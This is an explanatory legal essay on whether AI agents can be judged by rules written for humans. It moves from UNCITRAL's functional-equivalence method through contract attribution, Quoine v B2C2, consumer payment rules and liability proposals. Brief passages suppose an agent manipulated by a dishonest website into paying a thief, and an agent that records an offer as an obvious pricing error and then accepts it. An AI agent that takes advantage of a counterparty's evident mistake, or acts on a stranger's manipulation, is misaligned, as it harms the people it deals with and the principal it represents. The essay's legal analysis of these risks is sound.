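# Functional equivalence between human and AI agents in regulation, and where it breaks down

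## Functional equivalence in electronic-commerce law

Functional equivalence is a method for fitting old legal requirements to new technology. A lawmaker identifies a requirement's purposes, then accepts anything that serves them equally well. The method comes from electronic-commerce law, where it gave emails and electronic signatures the same standing as their paper equivalents. Its classic statement is the Model Law on Electronic Commerce of 12 June 1996, produced by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). UNCITRAL describes the Model Law as the first legislative text to adopt the principle.

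A newer question is whether the method also works for AI agents, so that the law would judge what an agent does by the rule that would apply if a human had done the same thing. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It might book freight, negotiate a price or file a form for its principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. The method was more selective in dealing with paper than the slogan "treat digital like paper" suggests, which matters for any argument that extends it to AI agents by analogy with email.

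### What the law wanted from paper

By the early 1990s companies were trading by email and by electronic data interchange, in which computers exchange data in an agreed standard format. Many statutes still called for "written", "signed" or "original" documents, and nobody could be sure a court would accept a computer file as any of these. UNCITRAL (1999) reported in its guide to enacting the Model Law that a few countries had rules on particular aspects of electronic trade, but none had legislation covering all of it.

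Trading partners mostly dealt with doubt about the validity of electronic orders by agreeing in a contract to accept them. But rules about form are usually mandatory, since they tend to reflect public policy. Companies cannot contract out of mandatory rules, so legislators had to change the statutes.

A model law is a template that has no force until a state enacts it, and the state may alter the text. UNCITRAL wanted to keep both the paper requirements and the legal concepts behind them, so it looked at the functions that paper had served. An easy alternative was to stretch the definitions, as the UN convention on the international sale of goods had done by counting telegrams and telexes as "writing". States could also have repealed their paper requirements altogether.

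Under the resulting method, lawmakers list the functions that the paper requirement performs, pick out those that are legally necessary, state them as criteria, and accept any technique that meets the criteria.

The requirement of "writing" shows how much the second step matters. UNCITRAL listed eleven reasons why national laws require it. For example, a written document gives tangible evidence that the parties meant to bind themselves, helps them understand the consequences of their agreement, can be read by everyone, stays the same over time, lets each side keep a copy, and allows for later tax audits. UNCITRAL then discarded nearly all of these reasons. A note in pencil is a writing under some laws, although it can easily be changed. An undated, unsigned sheet with a letterhead may also be a writing, and so is a forgery. Writing alone is the lowest level of requirement, and laws that set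 a higher one specify a "signed writing" or a "signed original".

Article 6 requires only that someone can read the information again. A data message, the law's term for information sent or stored electronically, counts as writing if its contents are "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". "Accessible" implies that people keep the software needed to read the file. "Usable" covers processing by computers as well as reading by humans. The drafters rejected "durability" as too harsh a standard and "intelligibility" as too subjective.

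"Original" looked harder. If an original is the thing on which someone first fixed the information, then no electronic message can ever be one, because the addressee always receives a copy. Asking about purpose gets rid of the puzzle. Traders insist on original weight certificates, inspection reports and insurance certificates because tampering is difficult to detect in a copy. The function is integrity, so article 8 requires a reliable assurance that the information has remained complete and unaltered since it first took its final form. Where the law requires someone to present the document, it must also be possible to display it. Additions such as an endorsement do no harm, and UNCITRAL compared the data that computers attach in transit to the envelope and stamp around a paper letter. (Documents that carry a right to goods, where there must be only one, needed a further rule on uniqueness.)

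The method also implies that electronic traders should not have to meet stricter security standards than people who use paper. Paper documents can burn and their signatures can be forged, so an electronic version only has to be as secure as the paper one.

One of the discarded functions of paper is to warn, since a person who has to read and sign a document may stop and think. Nothing in Article 6 reproduces this effect on a human reader. UNCITRAL instead let states exempt from the article writing requirements meant to warn somebody of a risk, such as the warnings that must appear on certain products.

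### The signature, worked through

In some countries, a contract for goods above a certain price is enforceable only if the buyer has signed it. If the seller has only an email from the buyer, does the email count as signed?

The first step is to ask what signatures do. UNCITRAL named three main functions: identifying a person, giving certainty that this person was personally involved in the act of signing, and associating the person with the content of the document. Depending on the document, a signature can also show that the person intended to be bound, claimed authorship, adopted a text that somebody else wrote, or was in a given place at a given time.

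The drafters then had to choose among these functions, and paper practice varies widely. For sales contracts of this kind, a stamp, a perforation, a typewritten name or even a printed letterhead may count as a signature, while other laws require handwriting and witnesses. The drafters considered writing a separate electronic equivalent for each grade of signature but decided against it, because detailed standards might have tied the law to the technology of the day. They kept two functions, identifying the author and confirming that the author approved the content. They did not separately require personal involvement in the act of signing, which a rubber stamp had never guaranteed.

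The third step turns those functions into criteria. Article 7 requires a method that identifies the person, indicates that person's approval of the information, and is as reliable as is appropriate for the purpose of the message, in light of all the circumstances. UNCITRAL gave fourteen factors for judging whether a method is reliable enough, including the kind and size of the transaction, how often the parties deal with each other, trade customs, the cost of alternative methods and whether anyone has insured against unauthorised messages.

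How reliable a signature method must be therefore depends on the deal. When a shop reorders the same stock every week, a typed name at the foot of an email from the usual address may well be enough. For the sale of an aircraft to a stranger, a court would probably want something harder to fake, such as a cryptographic signature backed by a certificate. An agreement between the parties to use a particular method counts in the assessment but does not prove that the method is reliable. Passing the test establishes only that there is a signature, and ordinary contract law still determines whether the contract is valid.

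UNCITRAL (2026), a draft that merges the commission's six electronic-commerce texts into one, keeps the structure of the signature rule but requires the method to indicate the person's "intention" in respect of the information, where the 1996 text required "approval". The new wording covers a witness, who signs a document without approving its contents.

### Two principles that travel with it

Lawyers often mention functional equivalence in the same breath as non-discrimination and technology neutrality, and it is easy to run them together.

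Article 5 of the Model Law sets out the non-discrimination rule: nobody may deny information legal effect solely because it is in electronic form. A person can still refuse a document for other valid reasons. Technology neutrality requires drafters not to favour a particular technique, so that the rule can cover later inventions without an amendment. UNCITRAL meant the Model Law to apply to fax as well as email, and excluded no communication technique in principle.

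If a statute requires a signed writing and a litigant offers an unsigned email, the principle of non-discrimination prevents the judge from rejecting the email merely because it is electronic. The litigant still loses because nobody signed it. Functional equivalence supplies the test the email would have had to pass to count as a signed writing, and technology neutrality is why that test does not require a particular brand of signature software.

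In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) pointed out that people who call for technology neutrality use the term in several different senses, and questioned whether it achieves what legislators want from it.

### How far the method spread

The Model Law has been widely influential. UNCITRAL counts legislation based on it or influenced by it in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. But the second figure includes 53 parts of the United States and 13 Canadian provinces and territories, which mostly took their text from two uniform acts of 1999 that the Model Law had influenced. States were also free to depart from the template, and UNCITRAL calls its list only indicative. Still, the list includes China, France, India, Mexico and South Africa, which do not share a legal tradition.

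Articles 6, 7 and 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce each end with a blank where an enacting state can list exemptions. UNCITRAL gave the example of cheques, which a Geneva convention of 1931 requires to be in writing, and asked states to use the blank sparingly. Wills are a common exemption. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, for example, does not apply to the law on making them. The formalities for a will protect someone who will be dead when any dispute over it begins, and legislators were slower to trust electronic substitutes for them.

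The method also covered less of the Model Law than its fame suggests. The drafters applied it only to the form requirements of writing, signature and original.

### Same words, different results

Others wanted to take the idea much further, and "What is legal offline should be legal online" became a stock phrase of internet policy. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law at Queen Mary University of London, critiqued it in "Online and Offline Equivalence" (2010). Lilian Edwards reviewed the article for Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, and Reed replied there.

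For Reed, equivalence means that the same legal principles should govern an activity online and offline. Legislators therefore have to choose those principles before they consider neutral drafting. Reed also separates two approaches that the word "equivalence" blurs. A legislator can apply exactly the same rule in both settings, or can aim for the same result, with a quite different rule if necessary. Reed calls only the second approach "functional equivalence".

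Applying identical rules online often caused problems. Early courts treated internet providers and hosts like newspapers or broadcasters, which made them fully liable for defamatory material their customers posted. A newspaper can bear that liability because an editor sees the copy before it goes to print. A host carrying messages from thousands of strangers had no such editor, so courts were applying the same rule without the prior review it depended on.

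Sometimes the solution is to rewrite the offline rule so that the same text works both online and offline. English fraud law used to depend on the victim's state of mind, which an online fraudster rarely knows. The Fraud Act 2006 made the offence depend on the fraudster's intention alone. This worked, but it required a funded project by the Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, and such bodies have limited capacity.

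For Edwards, the hardest part of applying functional equivalence is deciding what the offline counterpart is. A search engine might be a utility like the water supply, a distributor of other people's content, a copier of protected works, a publisher with a newspaper's freedoms, or a kind of trespasser, and each answer brings in a different body of law. Edwards suggested regulating the function and ignoring the label, as American and European law on online intermediaries largely does. That approach has lasted, although it leaves the courts much to decide.

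Edwards also thought Reed's article was too hopeful in finding no major theoretical obstacle to equivalent copyright rules. Edwards argued that easy copying, easy distribution and anonymity had upset the balance of interests that the offline rules assumed, so there was no longer an offline balance for online rules to mirror. In the reply printed by Jotwell, Reed called this criticism entirely justified. Reed wrote that a neutral copyright law would be fairly easy to draft if the interested parties agreed on what it should provide, but they did not.

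British policy later moved the same way, from equal rules towards equal outcomes. MediaWrites' 2019 commentary *The Online Harms White Paper* traces the change in official wording. In 2017 the government held that what is unacceptable offline should be unacceptable online. By March 2019 a House of Lords committee wanted the same level of protection in both places, and the White Paper that followed treated the internet as different enough to need its own regime.

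### From the medium to the actor

All of this law presupposes a person at each end of the message. The 1996 text defines the originator of a message as "a person by whom, or on whose behalf" someone appears to have sent it, and its article on signatures concerns the signature "of a person". UNCITRAL made the assumption explicit in 2026, when it said that the functions of form requirements presuppose an identifiable person, or a time, connected with something done to the document. The drafters replaced the paper but not the human or company using it. We call this approach equivalence of form.

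UNCITRAL says its later Model Law on Automated Contracting goes "one step further" by covering contracts made by software without human review. The Model Law still attributes each automated action to a person, by default whoever uses the system to perform that action (UNCITRAL, 2025).

Judging an AI agent's conduct by the rule for human conduct, which can be called equivalence of actors, is a bigger step. The new element now makes the choices, and it differs from a person in ways that an email never differed from a letter. Even counting such actors is awkward, because a single model, the trained system, can run as many instances at once for different principals. Each instance is a running copy of the model with its own task and memory.

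Rules written for people often depend on human limits, such as having only so many hours, working at a certain pace and having one body. Legislators seldom wrote these limits into the rules, because they had no reason to. An AI agent may lack them, just as an internet host lacked a newspaper's editor. Before anyone extends a rule from people to agents, they need to ask what the rule does, which unstated human limit it relies on, and whether an AI agent shares that limit.

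The writing requirement is easy to apply to AI agents. Its function is to keep words available for later, which does not depend on any limit of the writer, and a contract drafted by an agent can be reread as easily as one drafted by a lawyer. Paper also used to serve as a warning, because a person had to slow down to sign it. An agent that accepts terms for its principal may do so without anyone pausing to consider them.

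## How an automated act comes to bind a person

Around 2000, American legislators established that a contract made by people's machines can bind those people even if they never read or approved it. Courts may not reject a contract merely because no human reviewed it, and whatever the machine did counts as the act of a person. The legal rule that decides whose act it counts as is called attribution. This approach works well until something goes wrong. The law of mistake depends on what somebody knew or intended, and when two machines make a deal, there may be no person who knew about it at the time.

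### The American statutes

Most American law on this subject comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template for state legislation written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record "without review or action by an individual". Examples include an online bookshop's ordering system and a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stock runs low.

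The term "electronic agent" is a little misleading, because the official comments on the Act treat the program as a tool. Under that view, the person who uses it is responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. Whether software could be an agent in the common-law sense is a separate dispute. The drafters wrote in 1999 that programs might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition to cover such programs. A court can therefore apply the Act to an AI agent without an amendment.

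Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person", which can be proved in any way, for example by showing that a password system worked. The comments clarify this circular-sounding test with three purchase orders. In the first, the buyer types a name at the end of an email. In the second, an employee with authority types the buyer's name. In the third, the buyer's computer issues the order because stock has fallen to a set level. All three are the buyer's act. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing the order to the machine. The order's legal effect depends on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties and other law.

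The drafters put the employee and the computer side by side, and so came close to treating them as equivalent actors. But the employee in their example has authority, and the computer stays within its programmed limits. The examples do not cover an order that nobody who set up the system would have wanted.

Section 14 then confirms that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A contract ordinarily requires intention, which, according to the comments, comes from the earlier programming and use of the machine. Ordinary contract law governs the contract's terms.

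Section 10 of the Act covers errors. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. Another rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods, and not have benefited from them. Sellers cannot contract out of this protection. The law of mistake and the parties' contract govern all other errors.

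The rule protects the individual because a machine may ship the goods at once, whereas two people can often sort out a slip before anyone acts on it. The rule gives whoever runs the machine a reason to add a confirmation screen.

Congress added a federal rule in 2000 with the E-SIGN Act. Under the version in the U.S. Code (2011), a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute has no test for attribution, so courts must look to other law. States that adopt the uniform act may apply it instead of the federal rule.

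### The international texts

UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), which the General Assembly adopted in 2005, does much the same for cross-border business contracts. Article 12 bars anyone from denying a contract validity "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in each automated step. In its explanatory note, UNCITRAL warned against reading this as giving computers rights or duties. An automated message originates from the legal entity on whose behalf the system runs.

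Article 14 resembles the American protection for individuals. A natural person who makes an input error, typically by hitting the wrong key, can withdraw the affected part of the message if the other side's system offered no chance to correct the error. The Convention does not apply to purchases for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not directly protect ordinary shoppers.

The drafters of the Convention also discussed errors made by the machine. They generally thought that the person for whom the system operates should bear the consequences. Some had argued for relief where the system produces messages that this person could not reasonably have anticipated, and whether to grant it might depend on how much control the person had over the software. The drafters decided it was too early for a uniform rule and left the matter to national courts.

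UNCITRAL returned to the subject in 2024 with the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The law covers deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, whose output varies within a range of probabilities. The drafters had AI in mind for the second group.

UNCITRAL states in its guide to the Model Law that none of the provisions uses functional equivalence, although this is where one would most expect to find it applied to machines. The drafters acknowledged that automated contracting does not always have a clear counterpart on paper or in person, and relied instead on non-discrimination and attribution. An automated act can therefore have legal effect without anyone having to show that the machine does the job a human used to do.

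Article 7, the central provision of the Model Law, determines to whom an automated action is attributed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, for example in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure governs. Otherwise the law attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL wants courts to look objectively for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and what is customary in the trade. The person need not know about the individual operations.

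The Model Law includes those factors because earlier UNCITRAL texts assumed that each side programmed or operated its own system. The Model Law allows for people who use a system that another company runs and that they have little control over. It does not deal with any claim they may have against that company.

Article 7 also provides that an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. Like the American Act, the article determines who an act is attributed to and leaves the consequences to other law.

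In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot on its website. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. Moffatt recovered about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than a contract concluded by the chatbot, but the tribunal's reasoning matches article 7.

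Article 8, which UNCITRAL made optional, covers unexpected automated actions. If the party to whom the law attributes an action "could not reasonably have expected" it, and the other party knew or ought to have known this, the other party cannot rely on the action. An action is unexpected in this sense if the party to whom it is attributed would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had it known about the action from the start.

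During the drafting, some felt that existing law was adequate and that a special rule might interfere with it. UNCITRAL also admitted that article 8 departs from its usual practice of applying the same substantive law whatever the medium. Article 14 of the Convention does so too. The drafters have therefore twice concluded that treating machines and people alike was not enough to deal with errors.

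### Whose knowledge counts

If the outcome depends on what a party knew, a court has to find someone who could have known it. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, a trader that keeps offers to buy and sell available so that others can trade. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its quoting program. The program could no longer receive prices from other exchanges, and the number of offers on Quoine's exchange gradually fell. Two customers had been trading with Ethereum borrowed from Quoine. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that the customers might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.

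That price came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ethereum for times when the firm's software had too little market data. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 Ethereum for 3,093 Bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 Bitcoin per Ethereum. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

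Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake but behaved unconscionably.

The majority held that there was no mistake about a term. Both programs had run exactly as programmed, and the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The judges considered knowledge anyway. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, but the majority decided that for deterministic programs, the knowledge that counts is the programmer's, from the time of programming until the contract is made. The question was whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and had meant to take advantage.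 The trial judge had found no such plan. Boonen had wanted to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract.

Low and Mik, two academics whom the court quoted, worried that firms trading by algorithm would escape the doctrine of mistake altogether if only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted. They also worried about relying on what the programmer knew earlier, because a programmer can hardly know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority decided that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake.

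Quoine proposed a test that comes very close to equivalence of actors. It asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the deal, with all the information available at that moment, and to consider whether they would still have agreed to it. The majority called this "wholly artificial" because the parties had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the result.

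Jonathan Mance, dissenting, agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but thought that any human trader who saw these trades would have recognised a fundamental error. Boonen did so the next morning, and emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades took place. Mance thought Quoine should be allowed to undo the trades in equity, because nobody had suffered a detriment and no relevant third party had acquired an interest.

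So the judge who came closest to treating the programs like human traders dissented. The majority's approach makes automated trades more certain, which matters to people who make thousands of them. It also left Quoine liable for cancelling trades that a human trader at the screen would have had trouble defending, with the amount of damages still to be decided.

The majority's reasoning depends on tracing an output back to a programmer who chose it, as Boonen chose the number 10. When a model has learned from data, there may be no such person. Suppose an AI agent makes an absurd offer. The developer trained the model for thousands of tasks, the deployer wrote general instructions and the user asked for a good price, but none of them chose the amount offered.

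The word "deterministic" does not quite mark the boundary either. An operator can often set a trained model to give the same answer to the same question every time, but nobody decided what that answer would be.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state matters when a non-deterministic system makes a contract with no human involved at the time, the question that remains after *Quoine*. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a general rule under which courts would have looked for a party's state of mind in the design of the system and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. The drafters dropped the rule because national requirements vary so much, and left judges to find the relevant factors in each case.

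Part of the reasoning in *Quoine* carries over to learned models. Someone who discovers that an agent is profiting from other people's mistakes, and leaves it running for that reason, has the relevant knowledge regardless of who wrote the code. A harder case is an agent that records in its log that an offer is an obvious pricing error, then accepts it. If a human employee had noticed the error, a court would normally treat the employer as knowing about it. *Quoine* does not settle whether a log entry should have the same effect.

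### Ten lamps instead of one

Suppose a shopper in Ohio tells an AI agent to buy one lamp, but the agent orders ten. The shop's agent accepts immediately, takes the money and ships the lamps.

A contract exists because section 14 of the uniform act allows two electronic agents to make one without any human knowing. Under section 9 and its comments, the order is the act of the person who used the agent as a tool, presumably the shopper. The Model Law probably leads to the same result. The shopper set the task and receives the goods, although the company that runs the shopping agent may control more of its settings. The order can still be attributed to the shopper even though the shopper never expected ten lamps.

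The error rule's right to cancel does not apply here, because the shopper typed nothing on the shop's website and the official comment limits the protection to human errors. The comment calls an electronic agent's own mistake a "system error". If the shopper had typed 10 instead of 1 on the site, and the site had shown no confirmation screen, the shopper could have cancelled by reporting the slip promptly and sending the lamps back unused. Without that right, the shopper is left with any security procedure the two sides agreed on, and then the general law of mistake. Article 14 of the Convention would not help either, even if this were a business purchase, because no natural person made an input error.

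The law of mistake offers little help. A mistaken party often has to show that the other side knew or ought to have known about the mistake. UNCITRAL observed that this is "almost impossible to demonstrate" when the other side is an automated process, and gave that as one reason for article 14. Some customers do want ten lamps, so the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake. Article 8 of the Model Law doesn't help for the same reason, and even its first condition may not be met if agents are known to make this kind of error.

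An order for 10,000 lamps to a private flat would be different, because Article 8 lets a court ask what the seller ought to have known, even if its software flagged nothing unusual. But for ordinary small mistakes, a rule that protects individuals from machines offers no protection when the individual also uses a machine.

In a variation, the shopper tells the agent "10" by mistake. The shopper made this error while dealing with their own agent, but section 10 refers to the agent "of another person". The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the section more generously, saying that individuals may be able to avoid purchases made by a shopping agent that gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error, even if the error was theirs. When both sides have their own agents, this reading goes further than the official comment. It is easier to defend if the assistant belongs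 to the shop, or to a marketplace that is itself the seller, because the shopper is then an individual dealing with someone else's machine, which is the case the drafters had in mind.

Extending the rule to errors by agents may not be enough, because the confirmation screen relies on people usually noticing a slip of the finger when they look again. If a buyer's agent has wrongly recorded the quantity as ten, and the shop's agent sends the order back to ask whether ten is correct, the buyer's agent may well confirm it. The useful check is between the buyer's agent and the shopper. The company that runs the buyer's agent is best placed to build that check, but it may not be a party to the sale.

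Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, people who buy at a distance generally have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, with exceptions such as perishable and made-to-order goods. The right does not depend on who made a mistake, or whether anyone did. An amendment applicable from 19 June 2026 also requires traders who sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function there. The right exists mainly because distance buyers cannot inspect goods before ordering, which is equally true of buyers who use an agent. It therefore suits AI agents much better than the American error rule does, although the shopper may have to pay to return the goods.

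### Payments by an authorised agent

The shopper might try the bank instead. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit-card payments, and limits what a customer can lose through unauthorised ones. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card, code or other means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, this applies even when a relative or colleague goes beyond what the customer allowed. If you lend your card to your nephew to buy one lamp and he buys ten, the bank owes you nothing under this rule.

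If the rule covers AI agents by analogy, the shopper has to pay for ten lamps. The shopper might object that software is not a "person" who can be given a card, but the bank can then reply that the shopper made the payment, using the software as a tool.

Clemens reached a similar conclusion in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, written in March 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. On this reading, sharing login details with an agent would presumably count as authorisation, and Regulation E has no clear framework for an agent that then orders the wrong item or quantity. Clemens concluded that customers would lose the dispute rights they have for every other electronic transaction.

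That overstates the loss. A person who orders ten lamps by mistake has no claim under Regulation E either, since it covers errors in the transfer of money, not regretted purchases. Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which lets customers dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed, but if the agent ordered ten lamps and ten arrived, the shop did what it agreed to do. The gap is more serious when a dishonest website tricks an agent into paying a thief. The rule about lending a card is based on the assumption that customers can judge whom to trust with it, but few can judge how easily a stranger could mislead their software. It is also unclear whether permission to shop covers such a payment.

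The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces Regulation E, took up a related question in August 2025, when it asked for comments on who may act as a consumer's "representative" under its rule on personal financial data. Clemens wants the bureau to go further and confirm that customers who authorise an agent do not give up all their rights to have errors corrected. When Clemens wrote, neither Congress nor the executive branch had proposed any change to the rules for purchases by agents.

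### Disclosures that no person reads

Much of consumer law relies on businesses disclosing information to people, and Congress was more careful about allowing electronic disclosures than electronic contracts in general. Where a law requires written information for a consumer, the E-SIGN Act accepts an electronic version only if the consumer has agreed to it after a clear statement of the right to paper and the right to withdraw consent. The consumer must also give or confirm that consent electronically, in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" an ability to open the files. If an AI agent clicks through this on the consumer's behalf, it demonstrates that the software can open the files, but not whether the consumer can or ever will.

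A seller's failure to obtain the electronic confirmation does not by itself make the contract unenforceable. The statute also does not change any other law on what a disclosure must contain or when the consumer must receive it.

Congress did not trust the electronic form for some messages meant to ensure that a particular human finds out something in time. The Act's general rule does not cover notices that a utility is cutting off water or power, that a lender is foreclosing on someone's home, that an insurer is cancelling health cover, or that a product recall affects health or safety.

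Under section 15 of the uniform act, an electronic record counts as received once it reaches the right system in a usable form, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". The drafters compared this to a person who never reads a notice that came in the post. The comparison is fair for ordinary business messages, since people could otherwise avoid bad news by not opening their email. But an AI agent might receive a warning about a loan at three in the morning and accept the loan a second later, before the borrower has had any chance to read the warning.

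Whether a disclosure can be made to an agent instead of a person depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to let buyers compare prices and terms, an agent may serve it better than a human, because an agent can read all the conditions and most people read none. As with the writing requirement, a stored copy is enough to keep a record, but a warning works only if the agent passes it on to the buyer and waits for a response.

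UNCITRAL discussed adding a disclosure duty to the Model Law. Suggestions included requirements to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system, identify who deployed it and provide logs of its operation. The drafters left disclosure to other laws because a special duty would have created separate regimes for automated contracts and other contracts.

### Do human-centred rules slow agents needlessly?

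Clemens notes that companies in healthcare, food and finance operate under purchasing rules that assume a human authorised each transaction. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives to certify personally that they have designed and evaluated their company's internal controls. It is unclear whether the settings of an AI purchasing agent would count as such a control, or how auditors should treat an agent's logs. Clemens argues that businesses will build this uncertainty into their prices, and that workarounds will become the industry standard.

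Besides fewer rules, Clemens asks for updated audit standards, warning that without them automated purchasing could hide misconduct faster and on a larger scale. Clemens also accepts that existing law on authorisation, consent and liability should largely apply to agents.

The consumer-protection reply is that the human step is often the protection itself, and that removing it changes the bargain. The uniform act offers some support for this view. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, companies that offer shopping agents use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size partly because customers could otherwise avoid being bound by mistaken orders. These companies cannot remove that right with a clause making the customer solely liable. This is one reason many shopping agents still do not operate fully independently. Clemens would call these safeguards friction, but the drafters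 of section 10 hoped companies would adopt them.

Whether a log can replace a human act depends on the purpose of the rule. If a purchasing rule requires a human signature so that auditors can later see who approved what, a reliable log tied to a responsible manager could serve the same purpose, and insisting on the signature wastes time. But when a rule gives a consumer the chance to refuse, a log made afterwards is too late. Consumers can sometimes keep that choice without being prompted for every purchase. For example, a customer who sets a limit of one lamp and $60, which the agent's software cannot exceed, has made a real choice in advance, and the agent can then shop at any speed.

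## Arguments for and against judging AI agents as if they were human

Statutes on electronic contracts determine to whom an automated act is attributed, but whether the act was wrongful mostly depends on other law. Lawmakers wrote that other law for people, and equivalence of actors would extend it to AI agents. For example, if an agent sent a message that would be fraud coming from a sales clerk, a court would treat it as fraud.

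Almost everyone in this debate wants a person or a company, rather than the AI agent itself, to pay for harm the agent causes. They disagree about whether a rule made for humans is a good way to judge what an AI agent does, and whether a court could apply it at all.

### The reasonable person at the wheel

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposed a principle of "AI legal neutrality", under which the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. He argues on grounds of efficiency that unequal rules distort the choice between hiring a person and using a machine. If a chatbot costs a shop the same as an employee's wages, for example, replacing the employee still saves the shop money because it stops paying wage taxes. Abbott does not think AI has a moral claim to rights, and he does not advocate legal personhood for it.

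Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, has the opposite effect. If a person drives into someone, the victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have. If a defective machine causes the injury, the manufacturer is strictly liable, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Abbott argues that this makes automation more expensive even where it would prevent accidents.

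Abbott would therefore have courts judge the car's driving and ignore its design. The manufacturer would pay if a person who drove the same way would have fallen below the standard of a reasonable person. In an earlier article, *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott offered this easier standard only to suppliers who could show that their machine was safer than a reasonable person.

One of Abbott's examples is a child who runs in front of a car at night. If a reasonable driver could not have stopped in time, a human driver is not liable, and under the negligence test neither is the maker of a self-driving car. But Abbott expects that computers will eventually almost never crash, and argues that courts should then hold human drivers to the computer's standard. A human driver who hit the child would then be liable even if no reasonable person could have stopped in time, because a computer could have.

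Abbott's test has a problem in the years in between. The reasonable-person standard excuses people for not doing what they cannot do, such as seeing in the dark. Suppose the car's radar should have detected the child but missed her because of a software fault that the company could have fixed cheaply. The car drove no worse than a person would have, so under Abbott's test the family gets nothing, and the manufacturer is excused by a human limit that its product does not have.

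Ordinary product law would look at the fault. In the United States, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This test is already close to negligence, and Abbott admits to oversimplifying the contrast between the two. The proposal's real change is to compare the car with a human driver instead of a better-designed car. Abbott argues that negligence would still reward suppliers for improving safety, and treats neutrality as a default that lawmakers can drop for good reasons, of which the radar case looks like one.

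### Contributions that nobody can separate

Abbott's test works only if a court knows what the machine did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, start with work in which nobody can tell the human and AI contributions apart. They explicitly borrow functional equivalence from electronic-commerce law and apply it to those contributions.

Mukherjee and Chang's argument begins with copyright, patent and liability law, which depend on who wrote a text, who conceived an invention or whose act caused a harm. This is easy to trace with a calculator, which contributes nothing of its own, but much harder with a research agent. The user sets the topic, and the agent chooses sources, weighs them and structures the report. The user's reactions shape what the agent does next, and the agent's findings shape what the user asks for. They call this "fluid agency", because the agent's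 behaviour is partly random, depends on the conversation so far and adapts to the user.

They argue that better records would not solve the problem, because a log can list every prompt and output but cannot show whether an idea came from the user's hints or from the agent's elaboration of them. A rule that depends on separate origins will then either fail or need a further test of when origins are separable, and that test would be unworkable in ordinary projects. They conclude that if reasonable record-keeping leaves the origin unclear, courts should stop trying to determine it and treat human and AI contributions as equivalent when allocating rights and responsibility. They call this a pragmatic default and deny that it makes machines the moral equals of people.

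Copyright law would presume that the author is the human who orchestrated the work, or whoever commissioned it. An applicant would have to name the human in charge, keep records such as prompt and edit logs, and certify that a human had reviewed and approved the result. Clear evidence that the AI had worked without meaningful human direction would defeat the presumption.

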